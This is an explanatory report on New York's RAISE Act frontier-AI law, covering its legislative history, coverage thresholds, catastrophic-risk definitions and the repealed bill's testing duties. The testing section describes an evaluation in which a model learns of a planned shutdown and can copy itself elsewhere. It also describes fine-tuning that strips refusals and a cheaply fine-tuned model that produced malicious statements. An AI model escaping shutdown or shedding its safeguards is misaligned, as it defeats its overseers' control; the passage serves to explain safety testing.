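# New York's RAISE Act: testing, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI developers

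## How the law was passed and rewritten

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law that regulates developers of the most compute-intensive artificial intelligence models. From 1 January 2027, it will require the largest developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to publish and follow a document describing how they manage catastrophic risk. All developers of such models will have to publish a report with each new release and tell the state about certain serious incidents, in most cases within 72 hours. The largest will also have to register with a new state office, pay towards its costs, and send it summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of the models.

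The name "RAISE Act" has referred to two different texts. The legislature passed the first in June 2025 (the June 2025 bill), and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would replace almost everything in it. They did, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the replacement (the Amended Act), which is the law that developers will have to follow. Commentary from the weeks around the first signing often conflates the two and sometimes adds duties found in neither. For example, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists an annual independent audit, which neither text requires.

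### Basic terms

The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed to produce general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The models behind general chatbots such as ChatGPT are familiar examples. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the Act applies only to frontier models.

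A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. Testers pick a danger, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a computer network, and give the model tasks that represent steps towards it. They then judge how much the model would add to what an expert or a novice could manage alone. State Senator Andrew Gounardes (2025) cited one such result in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. OpenAI had found that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices.

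OpenAI published that finding in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes the model's purpose, how the developer tested it and what the tests found. The Amended Act allows a developer to include its release report in a system card, so a company that already writes one may need to add little.

Leading developers also had safety frameworks before any state required them, so much of the RAISE Act turns an existing voluntary practice into a legal duty. A safety framework is a company's policy on which capabilities it would treat as dangerous, how it tests for them, and what safeguards it adds when a model comes close to them. In the findings that open the Amended Act, the New York State Legislature acknowledges that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but says that not every developer gives the public consistent and sufficient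 information. In June 2025, Gounardes had said that many companies had promised to write safety plans but no law obliged them to, and that he did not want any of them to gain by cutting corners.

### How a chapter amendment works

A bill in New York can change completely after both houses have passed it. *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, explains how. The state constitution gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill once she receives it, or thirty days if it arrives after the session has ended, but sets no deadline for the legislature to send it. Under a longstanding understanding between the two branches, legislators usually wait until the governor asks for the bill. If the Senate passed it first, as it did with the RAISE Act, the sponsor can have it held until then.

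A governor who dislikes a bill can therefore leave it until December. Hochul did this with a ban on non-compete agreements. The legislature passed it in June 2023, and she requested the bill and then vetoed it near the end of that year.

In the meantime, the governor can negotiate changes with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor. If they agree, she signs the original bill as it stands, and the leaders introduce a second bill, called a chapter amendment, to write the agreed changes into law. Both houses must pass the amendment and the governor must sign it. No rule forces the legislature to pass it once she has signed the original, though MultiState says no legislature has yet broken such an agreement. Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any of her predecessors, on roughly one in seven of the bills that reached her.

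The procedure gives the governor more bargaining power than the sponsors, because if the talks fail she can veto the bill and they have to start again the next year. It also makes the statute book misleading for a while, since she signs a text that everyone involved has already agreed to discard.

### From introduction to the governor's counter-proposal

Gounardes introduced the Senate bill on 27 March 2025, and Alex Bores carried the matching bill in the Assembly. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) quotes a memo in which Bores said he wanted AI companies to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. Before the vote, the sponsors removed the third-party audits. They also removed the whistleblower protections, because Bores's office thought that existing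 labour law already covered most of the same conduct.

The remaining provisions, set out in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), still required large developers to write and publish a safety and security protocol with a detailed testing procedure. They also barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025). It had some bipartisan support, with two Republicans among the seventeen Senate sponsors listed in BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025).

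Industry groups asked for a veto almost at once. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, called the bill "exacting, yet vague" in its *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025) and compared it with European regulation, which it blamed for slowing growth. It also objected that AI is a national matter and that separate state laws would create a patchwork. The patchwork objection lasted longer because a governor could answer it without a veto by copying another state's law.

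The journalist Issie Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York. In December a political action committee called Leading the Future, which had received money from the same firm and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, released an advertisement attacking Bores, who was by then running for Congress. The sponsors later said their opponents had spent millions, but didn't give a breakdown.

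Supporters were pressing the governor too. Tech Oversight Project's *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (2025) pointed to the history of social media, where the parents said companies had known about harm to children and done nothing while regulation lagged behind. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urged readers to ring her office. It noted that the bill was among the last few to reach her desk, on 9 December, and suggested, correctly, that Hochul might be holding out for something closer to California's law.

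That law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier Californian safety bill, SB 1047, after heavy lobbying by technology companies. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025), and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers and caps fines at $1 million per violation. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), wealthy AI developers brought about significant changes to the bill before it passed. By December some people were also suggesting SB 53 as a basis for a national standard, which made it an attractive template for Governor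 Hochul, who wanted New York to have an AI law without being an outlier.

Hochul first proposed replacing the entire June 2025 bill with a nearly verbatim copy of California's SB 53, Lapowsky reported, citing two unnamed people who had read the governor's edits. With days left before Hochul had to decide, one of them summed up the message as "Take it or leave it." Critics of the proposal objected partly because it was redundant. SB 53 already bound the same companies in California, so a copy would mainly let New York's attorney general punish them too, and one source saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it. Critics also complained that a law intended to set a minimum for regulation would become the maximum.

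It is less clear why the governor went so far. One of Lapowsky's sources thought that the political action committee had frightened her, but called this a gut reaction, and a spokesperson for Hochul said that donations have no effect on government decisions. Money had also come from the other side, since Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought her campaign $250,000. The governor's offer also does not seem to simply copy what local industry had requested. Tech:NYC, which lobbies for New York's technology companies, had told legislators that it preferred some of the June wording to California's, according to the same sources, and the governor's draft did not follow those preferences. Tech:NYC declined to comment.

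### The bargain of December 2025

At first, the governor treated her draft as a best offer, City & State reported, and the legislators could not accept so much weakening of the bill. The compromise used her draft as the base and added several provisions. Comparing press accounts of the counter-proposal with the two bill texts shows where the main points ended up.

| | June 2025 bill | Hochul's counter-proposal | Amended Act |
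|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of a "large" developer | Spending on training compute | Yearly revenue | Yearly revenue |
| Ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Duty to report on a reasonable belief that an incident has happened | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

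The legislators also won wording that requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they *handle* a list of risks and procedures, where the Californian text asks how they *approach* them. They also obtained a dedicated office within the Department of Financial Services, with power to write rules and with its costs charged to the large developers. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors' announcement, also lists wider access to incident reports as a gain over California.

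The sponsors gave up more. Besides the deployment ban and the larger fines, they lost the compute-spending test, which would have covered companies with powerful models and little income. They also lost a clause on distillation, the practice of training a small model on the output of a large one. They had included the clause to keep companies like China's DeepSeek from escaping the law, and one of Lapowsky's sources complained that removing it "let China off the hook."

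Both sponsors nonetheless claimed a victory. Gounardes told City & State that it was credible to call the result the strongest law in the country, and Bores said that they had shown SB 53 to be a first step, not a ceiling. Berman and Oberfield, writing four days after the signing, thought that New York's law went no further in substance than California's. But a deadline of three days instead of fifteen is a substantive difference, and so is an office that can add reporting requirements by regulation. Gounardes was comparing the law with SB 53, however, and the governor obtained most of the changes she wanted to the bill that he and Bores had got through both houses. His claim is also weaker now, because another state has gone further on audits. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that an Illinois law taking effect at the start of 2027 has similar requirements and adds independent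 audits. The New York sponsors had dropped such audits from their bill before the June vote.

The industry group Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards clearer expectations and a less fragmented set of rules. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, by the journalist Caitlin Andrews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading developer, both expressed support. OpenAI's head of global affairs said he would still prefer a single federal standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which wants stricter rules, applauded both states but called their laws a starting point.

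### The signature and the approval memorandum

Hochul signed the act on Friday 19 December. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes that President Trump had signed an executive order meant to override state AI laws a week earlier. Hochul contrasted herself with the federal government, writing on X that it did not care about protecting people from the harms of AI and that she did. In her official statement, which Andrews quotes, she said the law built on California's to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states."

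When Governor Hochul signed the bill, she attached a memorandum, number 76 of that year, giving her reasons. She began by criticizing the bill. As Berman and Oberfield quote her, it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." She then announced that she and the legislature had agreed on "certain clarifications." According to the passage of the memo that Davis Wright Tremaine reproduces, developers would have to publish frameworks with standardized criteria and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. If an outside party had modified a model, the developer could describe in its report the limits of what it knew. A new office would receive the reports.

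The word "clarifications" understates the repeal of an entire article of law. The quoted passage presents the deal mainly as a set of additions and doesn't mention that legislators had also agreed to drop the ban on deploying dangerous models and cut the fines by 90%. This framing made political sense because it let the governor answer the industry's complaint that the bill was vague, while the sponsors could still say she had signed their bill.

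The Amended Act also differs from the memorandum. It omits the allowance for models that someone else has modified. Its duty to report is broader than she described, because a developer's reasonable belief that an incident has occurred also starts the 72-hour reporting period. Where they differ, developers have to follow the statute.

### The replacement text

Bores introduced the chapter amendment in the Assembly as A9449 on 6 January 2026, the day before the new session opened. Two days later, Gounardes introduced S8828, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). New York State Assembly's *A09449 Summary* confirms that the two bills are the same. The Senate passed S8828 on 28 January and the Assembly passed it on 11 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Hochul signed it on 27 March as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026.

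The replacement repeals the article that the June 2025 bill created and puts a new one in its place. The June 2025 bill was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. One section of the replacement, effective immediately, moved that date to 1 January 2027, the same day the repeal and the new article take effect. But counting from 19 December, the ninetieth day was 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the replacement. On a plain reading of the two texts, the original article was therefore in effect for about a week.

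As of early December 2026, the duties in the Amended Act have not yet begun. The state has opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. When the Act takes effect, the same companies will have been complying with SB 53 for a full year.

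## Which models, developers and harms are covered

A company has duties under the Amended Act only if it has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Its revenue then determines how many duties it has. The definitions are in section 1420 of the General Business Law, and nearly all copy California's SB 53 word for word.

### Frontier models and their developers

The threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations, each a single calculation such as one multiplication. The Act covers only foundation models, so it excludes specialized systems, however large. It would probably not apply to a model above the threshold that only designs proteins, even though such a model could be relevant to biological weapons. The June 2025 bill covered any AI model above its thresholds.

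A frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and who "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, possibly months before it releases anything. The legislature defined "person" to include individuals, companies and nongovernmental organizations. A non-profit laboratory can be a frontier developer, but a government agency that trains its own model apparently can't.

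A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. The revenue can come from any business in any place, so a small laboratory owned by a large retailer would count as large. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a laboratory that has raised billions but sold little would not count. A developer's status can change each January. If it had revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027, it would have only the basic duties throughout 2027 and the full set from the start of 2028.

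The Act does not cover most businesses that work with AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers.

| Duty from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Other frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
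| Publish a transparency report with basic facts about each new or substantially modified model | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to that report | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish, follow and review each year a frontier AI framework | Yes | No |
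| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about following the framework | Yes | No |
| Send the state regular summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use | Yes | No |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the Office's costs | Yes | No |

Section 1422 requires all frontier developers to report incidents, although the Act sets no express civil penalty for smaller developers that fail to do so. Summaries of the law sometimes assign a duty to the wrong group of developers. The law firm Davis Polk, for example, refers at one point to incident reporting as a duty of large developers.

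### The cost tests in the June 2025 bill

The June 2025 bill used spending to determine which developers it covered. The text published by the New York State Senate defined a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Developers were to count only the final training run and price it at the average published rate for cloud computing in the United States when training began, so a company with its own data centre couldn't avoid the law by citing low internal costs.

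The bill also covered a smaller model distilled from a frontier model, even if it did not meet the 10^26 threshold, provided it had similar capabilities and its computing costs exceeded $5 million.

The distillation clause would have covered fewer developers than some of its supporters hoped. The June 2025 bill applied only to "large developers", meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A company whose only frontier model was a distilled one that cost $6 million would have had no duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) also notes that the bill paired the clause with a high cost threshold that narrowed the range of developers. The clause would have mattered most for companies that had already spent the $100 million, because each of their cheap distilled models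 would have needed its own safeguards before release.

Under the Amended Act, a distilled model is a frontier model only if it passes the 10^26 test itself, and most would fall far short. The Act doesn't specify whether the computing used to train the larger model it was distilled from counts towards its total. That computing probably doesn't count, because distillation normally trains a separate model rather than modifying the larger one.

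The Amended Act also reduces the duties of laboratories with low revenue. A laboratory that spent $150 million on a training run and earned $50 million a year would have had every duty in the June 2025 bill. Under the Amended Act, it has only the basic duties and doesn't have to publish a framework or the results of any risk assessment.

*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the switch to revenue as narrowing the class of large developers. This is true of laboratories with more funding than sales, but the switch also brings some companies in. A company with $2 billion in revenue that spent $90 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations would have fallen outside the June 2025 bill, but is now a large frontier developer.

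As computing became cheaper, more companies would have fallen below the June 2025 bill's $100 million cost threshold. A training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million if 10^18 operations cost $1. Suppose that a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $139 million. At $1.20 an hour, it costs about $83 million, and the June 2025 bill would not have applied. The Amended Act applies at either price.

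A fixed compute threshold has the opposite weakness, since over time it may cover models that are no longer near the frontier. California's SB 53, enacted as *Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. A California State Assembly analysis shows that this review replaced a power for the attorney general to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. New York's Office can recommend changes to the law in its annual reports from 2028, but has no specific duty to review the thresholds.

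### Working out whether a model crosses the line

The Act doesn't prescribe a method for counting operations. Engineers usually estimate the computing needed for a model's main training run as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is approximate. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and engineers count only the ones in use.

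A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, would need about

6 × 10^11 × (4 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations

This is about a quarter of the threshold. To reach 10^26 in the main run alone, the developer would need around 167 trillion tokens, or a model with about 417 billion parameters.

The count includes the main run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt many tasks and adjusts it according to how well it did. If the developer in this example spent a further 8 × 10^25 operations on that, the total would be 1.04 × 10^26, just over the 10^26 threshold. If it had planned this from the beginning, it would have been a frontier developer since the main run started, because the definition includes the words "intends to use". If it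 decided later, it would become a frontier developer when it began the extra training.

In close cases, coverage will depend on which computing developers count. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning is used to generate the model's attempts, and the rest is used to adjust the model. The statute refers to "computing for" reinforcement learning, which suggests that both count. If half of the 8 × 10^25 operations went into the attempts and the developer left them out, its total would be 6.4 × 10^25. Abandoned runs and small preliminary experiments are easier to exclude, because they aren't part of the "original training run" of the finished model. The Office could settle these questions by regulation.

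### Fine-tuning another company's model

Some developers release their models' parameters for anyone to download and adapt. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it, and a start-up then fine-tunes it for legal work with another 10^24, or 0.5% of the original amount. Is the start-up a frontier developer?

The start-up's version is almost certainly a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run. But the definition of a frontier developer also requires that "the person" has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The start-up used 10^24 operations and the laboratory used the rest, so on the plain wording the start-up has no duties.

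A start-up that builds on another developer's model does not seem to have to count the computing used to train the original. A regulator could argue that it does, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the rule that the original run counts. But that reading gives little weight to the words "the person has used", and it would put transparency and reporting duties on anyone who made a minor adjustment to a downloaded model. Davis Polk notes that the threshold includes fine-tuning applied to a preceding foundation model, but does not address who must have done the earlier training.

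California's lawmakers addressed this problem in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Neither SB 53 nor the Amended Act has an equivalent rule, which leaves a gap under the narrower reading. If a laboratory trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another company adds 2 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model at 1.1 × 10^26. Neither company used 10^26 operations itself, so perhaps no one has to publish a report on the model.

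The original developer might also worry about being held responsible for what others do to its model. *More on SB 53*, an essay criticizing the Californian measure, argues that it appeared to make developers answerable for circumstances they couldn't control. The essay suggests adding a sentence saying that changes by unaffiliated third parties create no new obligations for the developer. Neither SB 53 as enacted nor the Amended Act includes such a sentence. But the duty to publish a new report arises when a frontier developer deploys a modified model, so the natural reading is that a developer has to report on the versions it deploys itself.

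Under the June 2025 bill, a company that bought all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model became its large developer. The Amended Act dropped this rule and defines developers as those who do the training, so a company that buys a model and trains nothing may fall outside the definition.

### The New York connection and the exemptions

Section 1425 limits the Act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State." Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A developer that lets New Yorkers use its chatbot is therefore covered even if its headquarters are in California or China.

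The same wording can cover a model that is never released to the public. If engineers in a Manhattan office help train it, the developer has developed it partly in New York. The Act doesn't apply if the staff, computers and users are all outside the state. A developer could in theory avoid the law this way, but that would be hard for one that releases its model's parameters, because someone else could run the model on a computer in Buffalo, and it would then be operating in New York.

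The June 2025 bill had the same territorial limit. SB 53 has none, and Morrison Foerster concludes that it may apply outside California. The difference is unlikely to affect any widely available chatbot, but it could matter for a model that a company uses only internally, in another state.

Section 1426 exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York State to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. A university that sold access to a frontier model would not be exempt for that activity. The June 2025 bill had a similar exemption for accredited institutions anywhere, but under the Amended Act a Massachusetts university whose frontier model operates in New York has to comply. It might qualify as a large frontier developer, since a big university can have well over $500 million in yearly revenue. Few universities could afford to train a frontier model, so this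 is mostly theoretical for now.

The Act also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing power for research, and its associated institute. SB 53 has no exemption for universities. Unlike the Amended Act, it has an exception for cases where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

### From critical harm to catastrophic risk

Both the June 2025 bill and the Amended Act address extreme harm and leave everyday problems with AI, such as biased decisions or invasions of privacy, to other laws. The bill defined "critical harm" and required developers to prevent an unreasonable risk of it, while the Amended Act defines "catastrophic risk" and requires developers to describe, assess and manage it.

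| Element | Critical harm (June 2025 bill) | Catastrophic risk (Amended Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more people | More than 50 people |
| Financial damage | At least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| Number of incidents | No limit | A single incident |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing such a weapon |
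| Autonomous conduct | Any crime in the penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | A cyberattack, or conduct amounting to murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Loss of control | Not a separate route | Evading the control of the developer or user |
| Link to the developer | Harm "caused or materially enabled" by its use, storage or release of a model | Its development, storage, use or deployment of a model will "materially contribute" to the harm |
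| Express exclusions | None | Public information, lawful federal activity, other software where the model did not contribute materially, and lost equity value |

The definition is wider in some ways, since it requires about half as many victims and a model that escapes its developer's control can qualify without committing a crime. It is also narrower, because harm from unconnected incidents can no longer be added together, and an autonomous crime such as arson counts only if it also fits one of the listed categories. The Act doesn't define "serious injury", "single incident" or "expert-level assistance". Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, considers expert-level assistance a relatively high standard. The phrase presumably means help as good as an expert could give, whoever receives it.

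The most important limit is on autonomous conduct, which requires that the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If hackers directed a model step by step in an attack on a hospital network and 200 patients died, the harm would fall outside the definition, because humans directed the model and the attack involved neither a listed weapon nor a model that had escaped control. The outcome is less clear if the hackers give one instruction and the model then works alone for a week. The lack of supervision during the attack is probably enough to meet the test, but the definition doesn't specify how to treat the original instruction.

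### Causation and exclusions

The June 2025 bill set strict conditions for harm done by a person, such as a terrorist who had used a model to build a weapon. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm. The person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and reasonably preventable through better design, security or safety measures. The Amended Act uses only the terms "foreseeable and material risk" and "materially contribute". Gluck is right to call this a broader standard, although the old conditions applied only to harm done by a person.

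Developers also have less reason to dispute causation now. Under the June 2025 bill, causation could have determined whether they were allowed to release a model. The Amended Act has no release ban, and the definition mainly determines what developers have to assess and disclose. Davis Polk's note on the final law still uses the repealed wording, describing the harm as "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's use, storage or release of a model.

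The exclusion for public information applies where a model's output is available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. If a textbook explains how a toxin works, a model does not create a catastrophic risk by repeating the explanation. The same answer from another chatbot doesn't count as a public source. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model combines scattered papers into a single plan or tells a user why an experiment failed. Each fact may be public, but the help as a whole probably isn't available elsewhere in a substantially similar form.

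The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, such as a military operation that uses a model, but not unlawful federal activity or the activities of state or foreign governments. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Section 1423 excludes losses in the value of equity. If an autonomous trading model caused a crash that cut the market value of shares by $50 billion, none of that loss would count towards the $1 billion threshold. Theft of the shares themselves might count, since property includes intangible property and the exclusion refers only to loss of value.

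All of this matches California's SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk with the same numbers, routes and exclusions in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code and excludes lost equity value in section 22757.16. SB 53's whistleblower provisions, in the Labor Code, use a wider definition that refers to foundation models instead of frontier models. A Californian safety employee can therefore be protected when reporting a danger from a model below 10^26 operations, a protection with no equivalent in New York.

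### Two examples

A user could get expert-level help from a model in making a nerve agent, release the agent in a train station and kill forty people. That is too few for critical harm under the June 2025 bill, and for the Amended Act's threshold of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries. If another fifteen people were seriously injured, the harm would be large enough under the Amended Act but not under the June 2025 bill. Even with only forty victims, the model may still have posed a catastrophic risk, because the definition depends on what was foreseeable. If the same help could foreseeably have led to hundreds of deaths, the risk existed before the attack.

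**A billion-dollar fraud.** A criminal uses a model to write emails and imitate voices, choosing the victims and supervising the work, and steals $1.2 billion from thousands of people over a year. The fraud falls outside both New York definitions. The amount is large enough and theft by false pretense is on the list, but the model acted under meaningful human oversight. If the criminal had instead left the model to find and deceive victims by itself, the conduct might qualify as autonomous. The developer could then argue that thousands of separate thefts are not a single incident, an argument that the June 2025 bill would not have allowed.

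## The testing duty in the June 2025 bill

The June 2025 bill would have required testing indirectly. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer would have had to write and implement a safety and security protocol that described its testing procedure "in detail", so it would have broken the law if it described a test but never ran it.

New York reprints a bill with a new letter after its number each time the sponsors amend it. The legislature passed the third version, Senate bill S6953-B.

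The bill defined "deploy" to include using a model as well as making it available to others, so a company whose own staff answered customer emails with a new model would have been deploying it. The blogger Zvi, in *RTFB*, read the word more narrowly, as giving outsiders access. The definition excluded training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with the law. Using one model to help build its successor doesn't clearly fall under any of these exceptions, because the one for development refers only to "the frontier model" itself.

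### What developers had to test for

The protocol had to describe how the developer would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths from a biological weapon. It also had to cover six ways that risk could grow. The bill did not specify particular tests, but a developer could have met each item with tests like the following.

To test for misuse, a developer could ask forty biology students to plan the production of a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus, giving only half of them access to the model. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing who wrote them. If the students with the model did much better, the model would probably also help someone who intended harm.

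Testing for modification means repeating that trial after someone has tampered with the model, for example by fine-tuning it to stop refusing harmful requests. Such changes can be cheap. In *The RAISE Act*, a spring 2025 interview with Alex Bores on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, host Nathan Labenz described a project in which researchers fine-tuned an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure code for about $25. The model then produced malicious statements on subjects unrelated to code. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can try such changes, so a developer that planned to publish the parameters would have needed to know how dangerous the model was without its safeguards.

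A model can also become more capable when someone runs it with more computing power, by letting it reason for longer or attempt a task many times. Suppose it completes one step of a cyberattack in 5% of attempts, and that each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

A tester who made only ten attempts would have a 60% chance of seeing no successes. The developer would therefore have to test with about as much computing power as a determined attacker could obtain.

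To check for evasion of control, testers could give the model a routine job on a simulated company network, let it find out that an administrator plans to shut it down, and leave it a way to copy itself elsewhere. They would also need to instruct it to escape, since a model that never tries unprompted might still be able to.

The developer could test the model in combination with other software by comparing the model's results on its own with its results when connected to a web browser, chemistry software and automated laboratory equipment.

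The last item was the model's use in creating another frontier model. Testers could have the model write training material, train a second model on it, and repeat the misuse trial on the second model to see whether it had learned the dangerous knowledge but not the refusals. Training a full-size second model would be expensive, so a developer would probably have tested a smaller one and estimated the full-size result from that.

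In the original March text, published by the New York State Assembly, the list covered only misuse, modification, combination with other software and the creation of another model. The sponsors added computing power and evasion of control in the A print of 3 June.

The B print also dropped a requirement, found in both earlier versions, that developers describe how their testing procedure assessed each of these possibilities. Labenz understood this requirement as a duty to explain why the tests showed what the developer claimed they did. Developers still had to describe the procedure under the B print, but they did not have to defend it.

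### Safeguards, records and copies for the state

The protocol also had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm, including cybersecurity strong enough to withstand "sophisticated actors". Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that the phrase meant hostile states, and that a company relying on normal corporate security was probably not doing enough. A separate clause required the developer to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment.

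The bill required developers to designate senior personnel to be responsible for compliance. It didn't specify a rank or limit the role to one person. Because the bill allowed redactions to protect employees' privacy, the public might not have learned the names of those designated.

Each developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, and send the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Either could ask for a fuller version, from which the developer could remove only what federal law required it to withhold. Hunton's law-firm summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, describes this as access to the unredacted protocol, which is nearly right.

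Every year the developer had to review the protocol in light of its models' capabilities and industry best practices. If it made material changes, it had to publish the new version and send it to the same two authorities.

The bill required a record of tests and results that "provides sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The developer had to make the record "as and when reasonably possible" and keep it for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years. AI Safety Newsletter's *The RAISE Act* gives the period as five years, which leaves out the time the model is deployed. If a company released a model in January 2027 and withdrew it in January 2030, it would have had to keep the record until January 2035.

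The bill did not require the developer to show the record to anyone, which weakened this duty. The state could request the protocol but not the test results, although the attorney general could presumably have obtained the results in a lawsuit. The bill also did not give outsiders access to the model, which they would have needed to repeat most of the tests. Earlier versions had covered any assessment of the model, but the B print limited the record to assessments that the law or the protocol required, so a developer could have left out tests it ran on its own initiative.

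### The ban on unreasonably risky deployment

The most contested provision, a single sentence, barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The wording was the same in all three prints of the bill.

The ban applied to particular deployments, so a developer could be barred from deploying a model in one way but not in others. For example, it might have been allowed to offer a model with strong capabilities in biology to a few vetted laboratories, but not to publish the model's parameters. The developer could release the model widely if safeguards reduced the risk far enough.

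Bores's case for the ban in the interview runs roughly as follows:

1. A frontier model could become able to give real help in causing critical harm.
2. The developer is likely to find out first, because it runs the tests.
3. Having found out, it may release the model anyway. Bores compared this to tobacco companies that knew about lung cancer and oil companies that knew about climate change.
4. A duty to publish a plan does not prevent this, because a company could publish a plan that commits it to nothing.
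5. The law should therefore forbid the release if the risk is unreasonable.

The comparison with tobacco is imperfect. Researchers could show that cigarettes were deadly by studying people who had smoked for years, whereas an AI developer would have to act on test results about a disaster that hasn't happened. This makes the decision harder, but it is also a reason not to wait for better evidence, which might come only after a hundred people have died.

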